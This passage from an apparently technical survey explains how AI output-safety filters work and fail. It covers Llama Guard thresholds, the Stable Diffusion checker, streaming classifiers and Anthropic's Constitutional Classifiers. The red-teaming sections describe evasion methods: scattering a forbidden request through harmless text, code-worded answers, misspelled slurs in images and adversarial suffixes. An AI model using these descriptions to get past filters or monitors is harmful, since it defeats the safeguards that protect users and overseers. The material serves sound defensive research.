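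People then label examples. Meta's team took the opening messages of 13,997 conversations from a public dataset, used a Llama model to write both cooperative replies and refusals, and labelled each message and each reply separately. The two labels can differ. A question about how to buy a tiger is harmless, but the reply "Go to the zoo, steal one" falls under criminal planning. The categories were very uneven in size, with 4,292 replies labelled as criminal planning and only 96 as self-harm.

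The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three quarters of this data to output "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories the text violated. The filter's score is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token.

### Choosing the threshold

The table shows invented scores for eight outputs and the result at three thresholds. The filter blocks anything that scores above the threshold.

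| Output | Score | Policy | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a pipe bomb | 0.97 | Forbidden | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Email impersonating a bank | 0.85 | Forbidden | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Stabbing in a crime novel | 0.70 | Permitted | passed | **false alarm** | **false alarm** |
| Veiled threat to a former partner | 0.55 | Forbidden | **missed** | blocked | blocked |
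| First aid for an overdose | 0.40 | Permitted | passed | passed | **false alarm** |
| Subtle encouragement to stop eating | 0.30 | Forbidden | **missed** | **missed** | blocked |
| History of gunpowder | 0.20 | Permitted | passed | passed | passed |
| Bread recipe | 0.02 | Permitted | passed | passed | passed |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.25 eliminates both misses but adds two false alarms. Getting all eight right would require a better classifier, because this one scores the crime novel higher than two of the forbidden outputs, and no threshold can correct that order.

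Researchers often summarise such results with the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged outputs that really are forbidden:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the table, F1 rises from 0.67 at the highest threshold to 0.75 and then 0.80. But the threshold with the best F1 is not always the best one to use, because F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and a developer may care far more about missing a bomb recipe than about blocking a novel.

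*DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi et al., 2024) recommends two thresholds for one of its classifiers, which checks prompts sent to image generators: 0.95 for normal use and 0.8 where a miss would be serious. On one set of prompts, the lower threshold raised recall from 96% to 98% and reduced precision from 96% to 95%.

A badly placed threshold can make a good classifier perform poorly. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 text filters in *Safety Reconstructed*, using F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and AUPRC, which averages precision over all thresholds. On a set of chatbot replies, Google's ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 90.9 out of 100 but an F1 of only 26.2. It ranked harmful replies well above harmless ones, but evidently scored most of the harmful ones below 0.5. A developer could correct the threshold using labelled examples from the service's own traffic, but often doesn't know in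 advance how common violations will be.

Setting a threshold is easier if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of outputs that score 0.9 are forbidden. Lek and colleagues found that several strong filters were often confident and wrong. They blame the usual training method, which rewards a model for predicting one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and so lets it rely on superficial cues. WildGuard, for instance, wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

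Their own filter, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how probable the whole text $x$ would be under each label:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 was 84.9, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8, but it was better calibrated and wrongly flagged only 12% of the prompts that sound dangerous.

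### Fixed classifiers and filters that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns the rules from labelled examples rather than from the written policy, so changing the policy usually means labelling new examples and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with 20 and 120 billion weights, that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and start using it immediately. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

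Llama Guard receives its categories as part of its input, and users can replace them. To train the model to use the list it was given, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category from a training example and changed the label to "safe". *SingGuard* (2026) describes a newer filter for text and images with 27 default categories, which developers can narrow, expand or replace while the system is running.

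Filters that read the policy have no clear advantage on familiar kinds of harm. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran several filters on the same public test sets. Their company, a chip startup, developed the last filter in the table. The PHTest and OR-Bench test sets consist of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Filter | F1, English replies | F1, replies in other languages | Flagged in PHTest | Flagged in OR-Bench's hardest set |
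|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.7 | 82.5 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 80.8 | 79.0 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | 83.5 | 81.5 | 9.8% | 7.2% |

Llama Guard 4 raises few false alarms but misses many harmful replies. It caught only 52.5% of them in the tests reported by *RealGuard* (2026). Some of these misses may be disagreements about policy, since each test set has its own taxonomy. The F1 comparison also favours Qwen3Guard and Polyglot, which can label content "controversial". For each test set, the researchers counted that label as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score.

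OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In its own test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every verdict was right. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of cases right, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking.

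Policies with exceptions are much harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. The easiest has about 16 separate rules, the next adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites the policy in invented terms that no model could have seen in training. The table gives the share of cases in which a model identified exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

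| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The jump from 2.0% to 42.3% suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a rule with an exception but has trouble doing so when the policy is long. Checking one rule at a time takes more computation, and someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rule. The models also tended to react to keywords. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or denied.

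These figures understate how well the filters would work in use. A typical conversation in the test broke about six rules, and a model failed if it missed any of them, whereas a filter that only has to block the reply needs to find just one violation.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is much simpler. Its developers had not documented how it works, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) explains it based on the public code.

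When the picture is finished, the checker passes it to CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts the picture into an embedding $e$, here a vector of 768 numbers. Because CLIP places a picture near the words that describe it, the checker can compare $e$ with stored embeddings $c_i$ of 17 forbidden words and phrases. It blocks the picture if, for any of them,

$$\cos(e, c_i) > \tau_i - a.$$

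Each concept has its own threshold $\tau_i$, between 0.18 and 0.22. The adjustment $a$ is normally zero, but rises to 0.01 if the picture also resembles one of three "special care" concepts, which describe children. For example, a picture whose similarity to "nude" is 0.185 passes because the threshold for that word is 0.19. If the picture also seems to show a child, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the user gets a black image.

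The code contained the concepts' embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the checker did nothing about violence or gore, even in pictures of children. It was also unreliable on sexual content. A picture's embedding reflects everything in it, so unrelated detail reduces its similarity to "nude". In one test of this weakness, about half the explicit pictures passed.

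The checker also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but it blocked none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP had apparently learned to associate Trump with one of the forbidden concepts.

In figures that El Khader and colleagues collected, the checker had a recall of 52% and a precision of 59% on a broader test set that included violent, disturbing and hateful content. A later image classifier with separate outputs for five categories had a recall of 78% and a precision of 87%. DiffGuard did best, with 95% and 94%, but unlike the other two it judged prompts rather than pictures, so it cannot detect a forbidden picture that results from a harmless prompt.

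Users who run the open code can also remove the checker. Rando and colleagues argued that removing sensitive material from the training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter. However, Brack and colleagues later found that filtering training data in this way had only a small effect on Stable Diffusion 2.0.

### Monitors that reason about pictures and video

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a different kind of filter for the company's video generator. Classifiers first check the prompt. After generation, the system scans the video's frames, a transcript of its sound and a written description of the scene. One of the final checks is a reasoning monitor, a model that takes images and text and is trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. Separate classifiers look for child sexual abuse material. The system applies stricter thresholds to users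 who may be under 18.

The older checker relies on CLIP's embedding, so it can measure only overall resemblance. A reasoning monitor can apply rules that depend on how the parts of a scene relate or on what the user asked for.

OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on videos from a version of the model without safety training. The filters blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of the forbidden videos, depending on the category. The highest rate was for self-harm, but that category also had the most false alarms, with 5.4% of permitted videos blocked, compared with 0.9% for extremism and hate. A stricter threshold for self-harm could explain both results, although OpenAI does not publish the thresholds.

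The monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.5 also applies a version of OpenAI's biological safety policy, because a picture can contain written instructions. The company measured the generator's dangerous knowledge by giving it biology and hacking questions and grading the answers written in its pictures. It concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk, but kept the biological filter as a precaution.

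### Missing context

A finished output may not contain the information that makes it harmful. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture containing the words "yellow fever". A filter that reads only the words can't distinguish between their meanings, because they name a disease when shown in a hospital but can refer to a sexual preference when shown beside people of a certain ethnicity.

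An exchange classifier can get some context by reading the request along with the output, but some facts are in neither. A video of a real person looks the same whether or not that person agreed to it. OpenAI therefore required people to opt in before Sora 2 could use their likeness, and marked the videos so others could trace their origin.

A filter may fail to combine information even when it has everything relevant. *Omni-UBench* (2026) reports that two filters built on the Qwen2.5-Omni models caught at least 99% of the harmful cases in HarmBench, a standard test set. They caught only 29% and 32% of those in SIUO, where a picture and a text are each harmless alone but unsafe together.

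A similar problem appears in text. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested filters on instructions for household robots. One instruction explained that a cat sat on the stovetop every evening and would burn her paws, then told the robot to turn on the stove. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged none of the 51 instructions at this level of explicitness. This may be partly because the researchers gave it policies modelled on those of chatbot filters, which may not cover household accidents. The model's scores were also so close to 1 that the threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of 1, and some verdicts changed between identical runs.

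### Checking the wrong channel

A filter can also examine the wrong part of an output. Image generators can now write legible text, so a picture of an ordinary street can contain a slur on a shop sign. Kumar and colleagues generated pictures with offensive words from five models and tested three ways of detecting them. The classifier with five categories flagged 6 to 16% of the pictures, depending on the model. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 27 to 46%, probably because CLIP had learned to recognise some written words.

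The best method extracted the text from the picture and passed it to a toxicity classifier. It caught 91% of the pictures from FLUX, which wrote the clearest text, but only 50% of those from SDXL. Image models often misspell words, and a slur with one wrong letter may get past the classifier even though readers would still recognise it. Some of the pictures that passed may have contained only illegible lettering, so the miss rate probably overstates the harm.

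### Updating the filter without retraining the generator

Despite these limits, filters let a developer change the policy without retraining the generator. Even a fixed classifier takes relatively little compute to train. Llama Guard's fine-tuning took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs. If a filter takes its policy as written input, the developer only has to edit the text, although the results on policies with exceptions suggest that developers should test each edit.

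OpenAI uses this flexibility when it releases new models. It often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. Safety reasoning requires a lot of computation, as much as 16% of the total in some launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which content Safety Reasoner examines. It also sometimes runs the check in parallel so that users don't have to wait, but they may then see part of a forbidden output before the system intervenes.

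## Can a filter act while the answer is still being written?

If a developer checks only finished answers, the system can hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, which makes the user wait. Or it can show the text as the model writes it and retract a forbidden answer afterward, when the user may already have read or copied it. A streaming classifier avoids this choice by stopping a forbidden answer midway, but, as *FreoStream* (2026) points out, it has to judge each token without the ones that come after it.

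### Why an unfinished answer is hard to judge

Many openings can lead to either a harmless or a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A classifier that stops the answer here will interrupt some legitimate explanations, but one that waits for certainty may let part of the procedure through.

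Checking every token also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and stops the answer at the first flag. If the errors were independent, it would stop about 4.9% of harmless 500-token answers ($1 - 0.9999^{500}$). Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but many streaming classifiers still wait for several flags or average the scores of neighbouring tokens before stopping an answer.

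A filter trained on complete answers performs poorly on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained several such filters and applied them to answers as they were being written. The largest, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it checked them whole, but 37% when it checked them token by token.

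### Labelling the harmful words

Li and colleagues trained their filter on labels for individual tokens. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 requests with answers, roughly 12,800 of them harmful. A language model first labels each sentence as harmful or benign. A program then marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences and leaves words such as "of" unmarked. This method is crude, since it would mark "window" and "night" as harmful in "break the window at night". The researchers chose it after trying two more sophisticated ways of finding harmful words and judging the resulting labels unreasonable.

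Their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns to score each token and, during training only, the complete answer as well. An extra loss keeps the two kinds of score consistent:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\big).$$

Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful, and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token in it. The loss is about 1.66 when $c_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.9 and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is 0.1, but about 0.09 when both are 0.9. The model therefore learns to give a high score to at least one token in any answer it rates as harmful, so the token scores carry some information about how such answers end.

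The system stops an answer once it has flagged $k$ tokens. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach the limit than a short one.

The largest version of the monitor scored 97.5 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. The ordinary filter of the same size scored 78.6 on partial answers. The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and it stopped over 80% of these answers within the first 30% of their tokens. The test answers came from the same process as the training data, so performance on other text may be lower.

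### Forecasting how the answer will end

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, avoid marking harmful words or the point where harm starts. Their classifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y}}\big[\mathcal{O}(x,\ y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y})\big].$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{\le t}$ is the answer so far, $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation, $\|$ joins the two pieces of text, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the score that an ordinary filter gives the completed answer. To estimate this average for a training example, the researchers have four language models write four continuations each and average the 16 scores. After "To build a bomb, first you must", most continuations are harmful, so the target is high even though nothing forbidden has appeared yet. After "The", most are harmless, so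 the target is low even if the answer later became dangerous. Classifier-guided decoding uses a similar forecast to choose each token, whereas StreamGuard uses its forecast only to decide when to stop the answer.

The version of StreamGuard with 8 billion weights averaged an F1 of 81.9 on six public test sets, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier of the same size that looks for the first unsafe token. Kavumba and colleagues also measured timing on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where harm begins. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of these answers by the end of that sentence and another 2.5% later. It missed 4.9%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Even when a filter stops an answer by the end of the marked sentence, the user can already have read nearly all of that sentence.

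The training target affects how readily the classifier flags answers. When the researchers used the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average, StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of the harmful answers on time, but it wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless answers to dangerous-sounding questions, up from 4.5%. All the targets depend on the filter that scored the continuations, so StreamGuard may repeat that filter's mistakes.

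### Marking where harm begins

HaloGuard 2.0 trains its classifier using the onset, the first character of the passage that makes an answer unsafe. If an answer opens with a refusal and then gives a forbidden procedure, the onset is at the start of the procedure. Tokens before the onset get the label "safe" and later ones "unsafe". In answers that turn harmful partway through, tokens within 16 positions of the onset count three to five times as much in the training loss, because they determine when the classifier reacts.

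Lenin and colleagues found that this labelling did not work on ordinary data. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in their first training set, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so a classifier could get most labels right by judging the request and ignoring the answer. To test for this, the researchers made 332 pairs of answers to the same requests, with one answer that became harmful midway and one that stayed safe. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and never the safe answer alone. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

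This shortcut casts doubt on other results too. In StreamGuard's timing test, every answer was harmful, and the harm began in the first sentence in 91% of them, so a classifier that judged only the request could do well. StreamGuard's low rate of false alarms on dangerous-sounding questions is some evidence that it doesn't rely on this shortcut. FineHarm is a better check, because about 6,100 of its harmless answers respond to harmful requests. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful request would have an F1 of about 80 on the harmful answers. The Streaming Content Monitor scored 97.2, so it must also use the answers.

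Lenin and colleagues corrected their classifier with 106,043 new examples, many of them safe and unsafe answers to the same request. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, because otherwise the classifier could have learned to tell them apart by writing style. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on this data and averaged its weights with those of the original.

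The averaged classifier, which has only 0.8 billion weights, scored an F1 of 83.6 on the six public test sets, up from 72.8, and false alarms fell by 38%. It still missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones. The F1 score is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers designed the corrective examples partly around errors on the same test sets.

Averaging also weakened the ability that the new data was meant to teach. In an earlier round, recall in the test of answers that turn harmful partway through fell from 72.6% for the corrected copy alone to 47.6% after averaging. F1 on the public sets rose from 76.3 to 81.0, so a developer who chose by F1 alone would pick the classifier that is worse at catching such answers.

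| System | Meaning of the training target | F1 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | This word is harmful | 97.5 (macro, FineHarm) | Stops after 18% of the answer on average |
| StreamGuard, 8B | The finished answer is likely to be harmful | 81.9 (six public sets) | Stops 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | Harm has begun | 83.6 (same six sets) | 47.6% recall when harm begins midway (earlier version) |

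Both newer systems are fast enough for live use. StreamGuard takes between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on the version. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token for HaloGuard 2.0, but they got this figure by dividing the 23.7 milliseconds one step takes by the 64 conversations it processes at once. A single user would wait the full 23.7 milliseconds for a score.

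### Holding back a little text

Even a good streaming classifier usually reacts a few tokens after the harm begins, and by then the user may have seen those tokens. For the most dangerous subjects, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short buffer of text. *SentGuard* (2026) is built around such a buffer. It checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next one, and shows the user only sentences that have passed. The paper criticises token-level classifiers as unstable because a sentence fragment often has no clear meaning.

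*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a buffering mechanism that enforces a narrow, explicitly stated policy on streamed text exactly as if it had checked the whole text before release. Like the banned strings used in constrained decoding, the mechanism cannot recognise a paraphrase or take context into account.

The system can also back up when it finds a problem, instead of ending the answer. *C-SafeGen* (2026) checks the text each time the model completes a claim. If the check fails, the system can return to the end of the previous claim and write a new continuation. This keeps the text that already passed but carries the same risk of repeated misses as redrawing.

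### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed the best-documented streaming classifiers for a commercial chatbot. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translate and paraphrase them, rewrite some as jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. To cover a new danger, they can add a category and generate more data.

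At every token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. Write $z_t$ for its raw score at token $t$ and $\sigma$ for the function that converts a raw score into a probability. During training, the prediction is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so that every token contributes to learning, and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training. The prediction then equals the highest probability so far in the answer. This matches actual use, where one high score stops the answer and later low scores cannot restore it.

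Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single jailbreak obtained answers to all ten, even when the graders required only half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant appeared to succeed, but a bug had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict for real use.

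The researchers then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. On automated jailbreak attempts, it cut the bypass rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic wrote in its February 2025 announcement that this rise, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, was not statistically significant.

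A public demonstration that month gave a less favourable result. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, whereas in normal operation it could have responded to the attacks.

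### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that later testing exposed. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless text, which got it past the input classifier. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes with code words that an output classifier could not recognise without access to the request.

Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first classifies the request alone, then each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues had tested a related classifier that read whole transcripts but covered only bomb-making.

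To compare the systems, Anthropic again paid people to attack them. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in about 226,000 on the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

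### Using a cheap classifier to select cases for an expensive one

Anthropic reduced this overhead with a cascade like OpenAI's two-tier system. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes any it flags to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because the larger one can still let those exchanges through.

If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses $c$, and a share $q$ of exchanges goes on to the larger one, the average compute per exchange is $c + q$. In Anthropic's version, $c$ was about one third and $q$ about one tenth, for a total of 0.43. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77% of the compute, so making it more efficient would save the most. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

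Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts on the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No jailbreak in the paid programme got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Reading the model's activations

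Anthropic next replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reads the generator's activations instead of its text. The generator computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. It is a single linear formula:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.$$

The vector $\psi_t$ joins the activations from every layer of the network at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that such a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

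A simple probe gives too many false alarms, so the researchers average its raw scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose 15 tokens score $-4$ and one scores 12. On its own, the 12 would indicate near-certain harm, but the average of all 16 scores is $-3$, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. In live use, the system applies an exponential moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

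The training labels cause another problem, because each one describes a whole exchange. Two answers may share a harmless opening even though only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout that opening. The researchers therefore weight the loss $\ell$ at each token by how harmful the probe considers the text at that point:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

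Here $y$ is the label, and the temperature $\tau$, set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores receive. If three positions have averaged scores of $-3$, $-3$ and 4, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it recognises the harm later. In a harmless exchange, the same high score is a serious mistake and gets nearly all the weight, so the penalty is large. This is appropriate because a single false alarm would end the answer.

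On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe had a bypass rate of about 1.4%, almost matching a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than either alone.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

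$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

### Comparing Anthropic's four systems

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic also ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The table gives compute use relative to the old pair of classifiers.

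| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

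Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the findings were random and independent, testers would find one or none almost half the time even if the final system were no better than the cascade, and about 12% of the time if it were no better than the old design. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, so the test conditions differed.

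The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-point rise in refusals measured in 2025. Its later version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is probably below 0.05%.

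Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less useful. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Such a model would be much less reliable for a person who needs correct instructions for many steps. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

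### Later probes

Google reached a similar conclusion about cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its best probes outperformed language models used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain, although the uncertainty in that result was large. *PGuard* also supports a cascade, in which a separate reasoning model examines whatever the token-level classifier flags. To save computation, the classifier can report a score only every few tokens while still taking all the text into account.

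*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, published in November 2026 by Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, describes a probe the company built for long sessions in which its model, Beam, uses tools. Anthropic's probe mainly averages recent scores, but this one keeps a running memory of the session, so an earlier message can affect how it scores a later one. It has only about 350,000 weights. The researchers divided each training session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. Compared with using one label per session, this made the probe better at locating harm but slightly worse at detecting whether a session contained any.

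The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text. The comparison favours the probe because it had trained on more than a million labelled chunks, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On short, isolated requests, language models were better at catching harm with few false alarms. They also flagged at most 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe.

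Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. The probe would have cut the bypass rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, and it flagged most of the successful attacks before the answer began. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Even without such adaptation, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

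Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed the service when the service held each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the service then needed five processors instead of four.

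## Which method holds up when the same policy is enforced in different ways?

Tests of trained models and tests of filters usually differ in policy, model and attacker, so readers cannot tell from their bypass rates which method is better. A few studies fix the policy and vary only the method. In the simplest, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan tried to stop three language models from writing the word "purple".

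### Defining a policy and enforcing it

Kim and colleagues divide any safeguard into a definition of which outputs are forbidden and enforcement that keeps the system from delivering them. $D^*$ is the set of outputs that people want to forbid, and $\hat{D}$ is the set that the safeguard treats as forbidden. An attacker can exploit a gap in the definition by obtaining an output that is in $D^*$ but not in $\hat{D}$, or defeat the enforcement by obtaining one that is in $\hat{D}$. Ordinary jailbreak tests don't distinguish between these two failures. If a chatbot helps a poisoner, the developer may never have labelled that kind of advice as forbidden, or may have labelled it but failed to train the model to withhold it.

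The rule about "purple" has no such gap. It forbids any output that contains "purple" or "Purple" and permits all others, so $\hat{D} = D^*$ and all failures come from enforcement.

The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions on 17 topics that might lead a model to use the word "purple", and kept 285 for testing. They then trained three models with 7 billion weights each, using DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rejected answer was always the one containing "purple". After training, one model replied that red and blue make a colour "intermediate between the two".

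Next, an attacker with full access to the weights ran an automated search for strings that, when added to a question, would make the models use the word. The researchers trained the models against ten of these strings, tested them on ten new ones, and then repeated the search against the newly trained models. The table shows the share of answers that avoided the word.

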